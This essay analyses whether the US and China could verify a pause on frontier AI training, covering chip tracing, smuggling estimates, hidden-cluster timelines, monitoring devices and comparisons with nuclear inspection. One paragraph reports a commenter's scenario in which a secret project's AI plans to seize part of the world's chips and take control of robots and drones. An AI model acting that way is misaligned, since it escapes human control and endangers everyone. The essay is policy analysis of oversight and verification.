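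China would therefore find it easier to cheat without anybody at home revealing it, while America is more likely to leave publicly after an election. Good inspections would help mainly with cheating. Each country would also need to be safe if the other left, for instance because the country that left would need a long time to restart training. China doesn't have that protection now, because American companies have most of the chips and could resume training within days.

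## Whether each side could check the other

The Supporter in Alexander's dialogue says "the math mostly works out" for two countries monitoring each other's data centres. For that to be true, inspectors would have to find nearly all of a country's AI chips and tell what those chips were computing. Researchers have worked out in some detail how to find the chips, and the numbers are fairly encouraging. They know much less about how to tell what the chips are computing.

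### Why inspectors would count chips

Chips are harder to move across borders than data, training methods or skilled people. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have enough of it for frontier work.

The supply chain is also narrow, because only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips. In January 2026, the research institute Epoch AI added up the sales of five chip vendors and put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*), a unit that converts every chip into Nvidia H100s based on how many operations it can perform per second. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, according to its *Hyperscalers control most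 compute*. Chinese inspectors could therefore see most of America's chips by visiting a handful of owners.

Together, all these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A single H100 draws 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them needs the power supply of a city, and satellites can detect its substations and waste heat. A cheat might put the chips in a building that already has that much power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. Outsiders already do some of this work without a treaty. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's staff map American sites from satellite images, building permits and other local documents.

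### How Plan A would find them

Plan A starts with new chips, because they are the easiest to control. Both governments would tell designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and each would send auditors to the other's factories. America already has part of such a system. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that in January 2026 the Trump administration made chipmakers verify who their customers were and have an outside laboratory test the chips, as part of its scheme for selling certain chips to China.

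*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how, in the scenario, the two governments then trace the chips that companies have already bought. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them at once. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, which by then is about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Analysts compare buyers' declarations with sellers'. They cannot trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners had scrapped the chips. Satellite images reveal about half of the missing chips, and both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest.

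All new training stops during that first year. Companies can keep running existing models, and each country installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training new ones. Nearly all the chips end up in licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can enter, which Alexander calls "whitesites" in his Astral Codex Ten post on Plan A.

Alexander's figure of 98.5% is hard to trace. He attributes it to the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, but Hamamoto found that in the scenario itself, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, quotes the supplement's estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving America unambiguous evidence.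 Alexander may have rounded 1.4% up to 1.5% and subtracted it from 100%.

If so, he also changed what the percentage refers to. He writes that America could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection, but the supplement's range is a share of the world's chips, and China has only a small part of them. In early 2026, 1.4% of the world's stock was about 210,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a tenth of China's stock. The range is an 80% confidence interval, so if the remaining probability is split evenly, the supplement implies about a one-in-ten chance that China could hide more than the upper end of the range.

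The scale of smuggling gives some idea of how well chips are traced today. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Even the low figure is almost 2% of the world's stock, which is more than the share of sales that Plan A's inspectors fail to trace. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving. Estimating China's stock from how much its people use AI is no more precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by assuming that about 20% of China's chips were working at any moment, and finds that changing this figure by one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000.

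These estimates come from outsiders, and inspectors who could read sales ledgers and enter buildings would make much better ones. Past smuggling will also matter less as the world's stock of chips grows. Plan A's threshold of 0.001% implies about 280 million H100-equivalents by the end of the decade, and all the chips smuggled through 2025 would be well under 1% of that. But smuggled chips will remain a small share only if governments get smuggling under control before the deal.

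Scher and colleagues give inspectors a stricter timetable than Plan A does. Inspectors would have one day to find every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100, and two years for those above 16. The deadlines roughly match the time that a cluster of each size needs for a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips, for instance, would need about twelve days, so inspectors who met the ten-day deadline would find it just before the run finished. Only the very largest clusters could finish within the first day, and they are too big to hide.

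### What China could do with 1.5% of its chips

Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, which it calls roughly a third of the country's total. That puts the total at about 2 million at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that would be 30,000.

Scher and colleagues' tables imply that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second during training, so 30,000 of them would perform 3 × 10¹⁹ per second. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 30,000 chips would need about 17 million seconds, or a little over six months, to perform that many.

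That is much faster than "over a decade" suggests. However, Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how long the hidden chips would take to complete larger training runs, and includes the larger hidden stock that would be possible under the supplement's upper estimate.

| Training run | With 30,000 hidden chips (1.5% of China's) | With 210,000 hidden chips (1.4% of the world's) |
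|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty | 9 hours | 80 minutes |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 4 | 6 months | 4 weeks |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, after one more year of growth | 2.6 years | 4.5 months |
| 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP, after two more years of growth | 13 years | 1.9 years |

The table favours the cheating side by assuming that all its chips work together in one place. A site with 30,000 H100s would draw about 21 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding sites with more than 10,000 chips. They rate the images as only somewhat useful at 1,000 chips and do not count on them at 100. China could split its hidden chips among thirty sites, but it would then have to train one model across all of them. Alexander reports that the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

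The Supporter's numerical argument is therefore strong if a country hides 30,000 chips and has to catch up with a fast-moving frontier. It is much weaker if the country hides a tenth of its chips, or if the pause keeps the frontier at its 2025 level.

### Why Plan A's authors still expect a decade

The AI Futures Project's middle estimate for a hidden project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of the deal, according to the comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. This is before allowing for the chance that somebody finds them. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year until the start of 2029, a project of that size could complete one in about three years. So the "over a decade" figure must be based on something other than the length of a training run.

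Much of it depends on the definition of success. The question is when China could get an AI that rapidly improves itself and gives China a decisive advantage over everybody else. Researchers would first need computing power for a great many experiments, and the rest of the world would be getting stronger in the meantime. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, forty thousand times as many as the hidden project.

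One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thought the abundance of chips was a danger. A secret project with a slightly smarter AI could use it to plan how to seize a few percent of the world's legal chips, then connect the AI to the robots and drones that Plan A's economy had already built. In a poorer world, the project would have to build all of that first, in view of satellites. He was otherwise less worried about secret projects than the authors were, and put the chance that spies would discover one at over 70%. He also believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would ruin a thirteen-year training run unless the project could smuggle in replacements.

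The decade also depends on when the deal begins. *Additional research for Plan A* calls covert projects "much more worrying" if the agreement comes after AI has largely taken over AI research, because a hidden project would then start with its own AI researchers. It recommends a deal at least a year before AI can fully automate the writing of code, and preferably earlier.

But the most important assumption is how fast training methods improve. Suppose a run would take *T* years with today's methods, and better methods cut the computing it needs by a factor of *r* each year. A project that waits *t* years before starting will finish after *t* + *T*/*r*ᵗ years. If methods improve threefold a year, as they have recently, the thirteen-year run in the table finishes soonest if the project waits about two and a half years to start, and the model is ready in a little over three years in total. If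 governments slow this progress by half, so that a threefold improvement takes two years, the project takes about five and a half years. To make it take a decade, they would have to hold improvement to about 20% a year.

This is only one training run, so it can't refute the authors' more detailed model. But it shows why they put so much effort into slowing research on methods, and why the result would be sensitive to failure there.

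### Seeing what the known chips are doing

Most of China's chips would be in places that American inspectors knew about, and the inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly to train a large model, while a small group can answer users by itself. During a complete halt to training, inspectors could therefore use a device that limits the traffic between groups of chips, which would allow inference but make large training runs extremely slow. The difference between training and inference is getting less clear, because newer models learn partly by trial and error and spend much of their training generating answers, which looks a lot like inference.

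Inspectors have a harder job once companies are allowed to train some models but not others, as they would be under Plan A from 2030. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent ways to check such rules. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. These are nearly ready because governments have used them for decades, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picks loyal staff and threatens them.

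The other three methods rely on equipment. Security features inside the chips could keep a tamper-proof record of what each chip did. This would give the clearest view, but each country would have to trust chips that the other had designed or made, and might have to replace many of its current chips. Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between chips, copy some of the traffic, and compare it with what the operator had declared. Or they could measure a data centre's electricity use, estimate from that how much computing it had done, and rerun a sample of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trusted. If the declared work did not account for all the computing, the operator might be hiding the rest.

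This accounting has to be very exact. Suppose power meters could estimate a site's computing to within 5%. An operator could then use 5% of its chips for secret work without causing a visible discrepancy. Across China's whole stock, that would be the equivalent of 100,000 chips, all in inspected buildings, which is over three times the 30,000 in the hidden-chip example. The problems that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved include predicting how much power a given task should use and spotting code and data designed to fool the check.

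| Method | What it would show | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, satellite images and site visits | Where large groups of chips are | Usable now, if governments allow access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Nearly ready, but of uncertain reliability |
| Data centres used only for AI and kept away from military bases | Power use and activity that inspectors can interpret | One to two years |
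| Plan A's first monitoring equipment | Whether a known site is training a model | One to two years, according to Alexander |
| Cable taps and power sensors, with analysis | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Important problems unsolved |
| Security features in the chips | What each chip has run | Important problems unsolved, and may need new chips |

The entry about separate data centres comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which rates the idea as highly feasible. Inspectors would learn little from power meters if half the building were running something else, and an army would not want foreign visitors on its bases.

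Alexander is more optimistic about monitoring equipment than Baker and colleagues, who warn that states could probably get around the devices until there is substantial progress. He has recommended grants to organisations building the equipment, so he has looked into it but may also be inclined to expect success. Both could be right, because equipment that confirms a complete halt to training is easier to build than equipment that checks which kind of training a company is doing. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, so inspections wouldn't have to wait for the equipment.

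These methods suit data centres much better than weapons. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as drones. A pause on frontier training avoids most of that problem because the training happens in data centres.

### Phones and ordinary processors

A commenter on the dialogue at Astral Codex Ten suggested that China could train AI without data centres, by updating the messaging app WeChat to reserve 2% of the battery on each of about 1.5 billion phones for training. Another commenter suspected that the total power would be negligible and asked whether anyone had calculated it.

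If a phone's battery holds 15 watt-hours and people charge it once a day, 2% is 0.3 watt-hours a day. Over 1.5 billion phones, that is 450 megawatt-hours a day, an average of about 19 megawatts, or enough to run some 27,000 H100s. The phones would use nearly as much electricity as the 30,000 hidden chips.

Training an AI on phones would fail because phones can't exchange data quickly enough. As a reader pointed out, AI companies train on chips with more than 80 gigabytes of memory each, connected at around 800 gigabits per second. A phone has perhaps a tenth of that memory, and a good mobile connection of 50 megabits per second is 16,000 times slower, so the phones would spend nearly all their time waiting for data from one another. Projects that study proteins have successfully used volunteers' home computers because they can send each machine a small, separate piece of work.

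Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. He thinks the Chinese government might just be able to organise this, but not secretly. That seems right, since the devices would need a software update, and any engineer who took it apart could find the code. But at current growth rates, the world's consumer devices will have twice as much computing power by the mid-2030s, well before Plan A's pause ends, so a smaller share of them would be enough. Plan A's response would be to tax devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI.

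A warehouse of ordinary server processors would avoid the slow mobile connections. But Alexander says it would take hundreds of smaller chips to equal one H100 on paper, and more in practice because of delays and memory limits. Even if a hundred processors could match one H100, replacing 30,000 hidden H100s would take 3 million. At 100 watts each, they would use 300 megawatts, about fourteen times as much as the H100s. The processors would be easy to find, but harder to recognise as a violation, because cloud companies run huge numbers of them for legitimate purposes. Inspectors would also have to check what some ordinary data centres were doing.

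### Better methods that need fewer chips

The objection about better methods is more serious than the one about phones, because counting chips doesn't address it. A commenter on *AI 2040* expected researchers to discover and publish a method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. He wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may tell one another, as America has done with military radar since the Second World War. He also wanted America and China to station officials in each other's laboratories.

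There is no known physical reason such a method could not exist. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* used a common estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. One H100 performs roughly as many, although estimates for the brain differ by several orders of magnitude. Others thought a sudden breakthrough unlikely. One replied that around 90% of progress in methods depends on having large amounts of computing power to develop and use them. If so, a pause on large training runs would slow that progress too.

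Secrecy would not solve the problem between the two governments either. Another commenter pointed out that if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any efficient method immediately and could run it in secret. The agreement would then last only if both were too afraid of the technology to use it.

Plan A aims to slow the improvement of methods and get most of its progress from adding chips, because a secret project can copy a published method but not a data centre. The requirement to publish research is supposed to help by making it less profitable to look for new methods. One commenter said that Romeo Dean, who led the plan's work on verification, has conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing. A critic doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than half. He imagined an understaffed American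 agency trying to find out what an Indian company had changed in its training data, while American companies copied the change and the president was busy with other things. If he is right, the thirteen-year training run would take about five and a half years.

### How it compares with nuclear inspection

The Supporter's claim that monitoring data centres would be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring is believable when the task is counting chips. From 1988, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors were stationed for thirteen years outside a rocket factory in Utah, while Americans watched one in Votkinsk, Russia. New START allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year, some of them at bases with nuclear weapons ready to launch. Auditors in a chip factory would see less dangerous secrets. They would also have an easier time than inspectors from the International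 Atomic Energy Agency, who try to notice if a country diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium, about enough for one bomb. Thirty thousand H100s are far bulkier than that and need constant power.

China has accepted much less nuclear inspection than America has. It lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some civilian nuclear sites that it has volunteered, but has never let a rival's inspectors count its nuclear weapons.

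Checking what the chips compute would be more intrusive than counting them. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. To tell whether a chip is training a forbidden model, an inspector needs some information about the work itself, which might include a company's best methods or its customers' private data. Baker and colleagues want machines to analyse this information confidentially and report only whether the operator has broken a rule. Scher and colleagues found a partial precedent in the 1991 START I treaty, under which the two sides exchanged the measurements their missiles transmitted during test flights.

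Nuclear material also leaves evidence that computing does not. Inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium on a wall years after the equipment is gone, but a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. Inspectors checking for AI training would therefore have to watch data centres continuously or rely on records that nobody could alter.

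Alexander thinks most people would hardly notice the proposed rules, which he compares to American controls on drugs such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. He expects the rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, and nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. He admits there would be one real loss of freedom, because from 2030 companies could no longer train new models for anyone to download.

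The plan would eventually require more of governments than nuclear inspections have. Alexander writes that the chips would carry software letting either America or China shut them down at any time, with cruder switches used until that software is ready. Because much of each economy would be running on those chips by the 2030s, this would be like letting each country turn off the other's power stations, which no arms control treaty has done.
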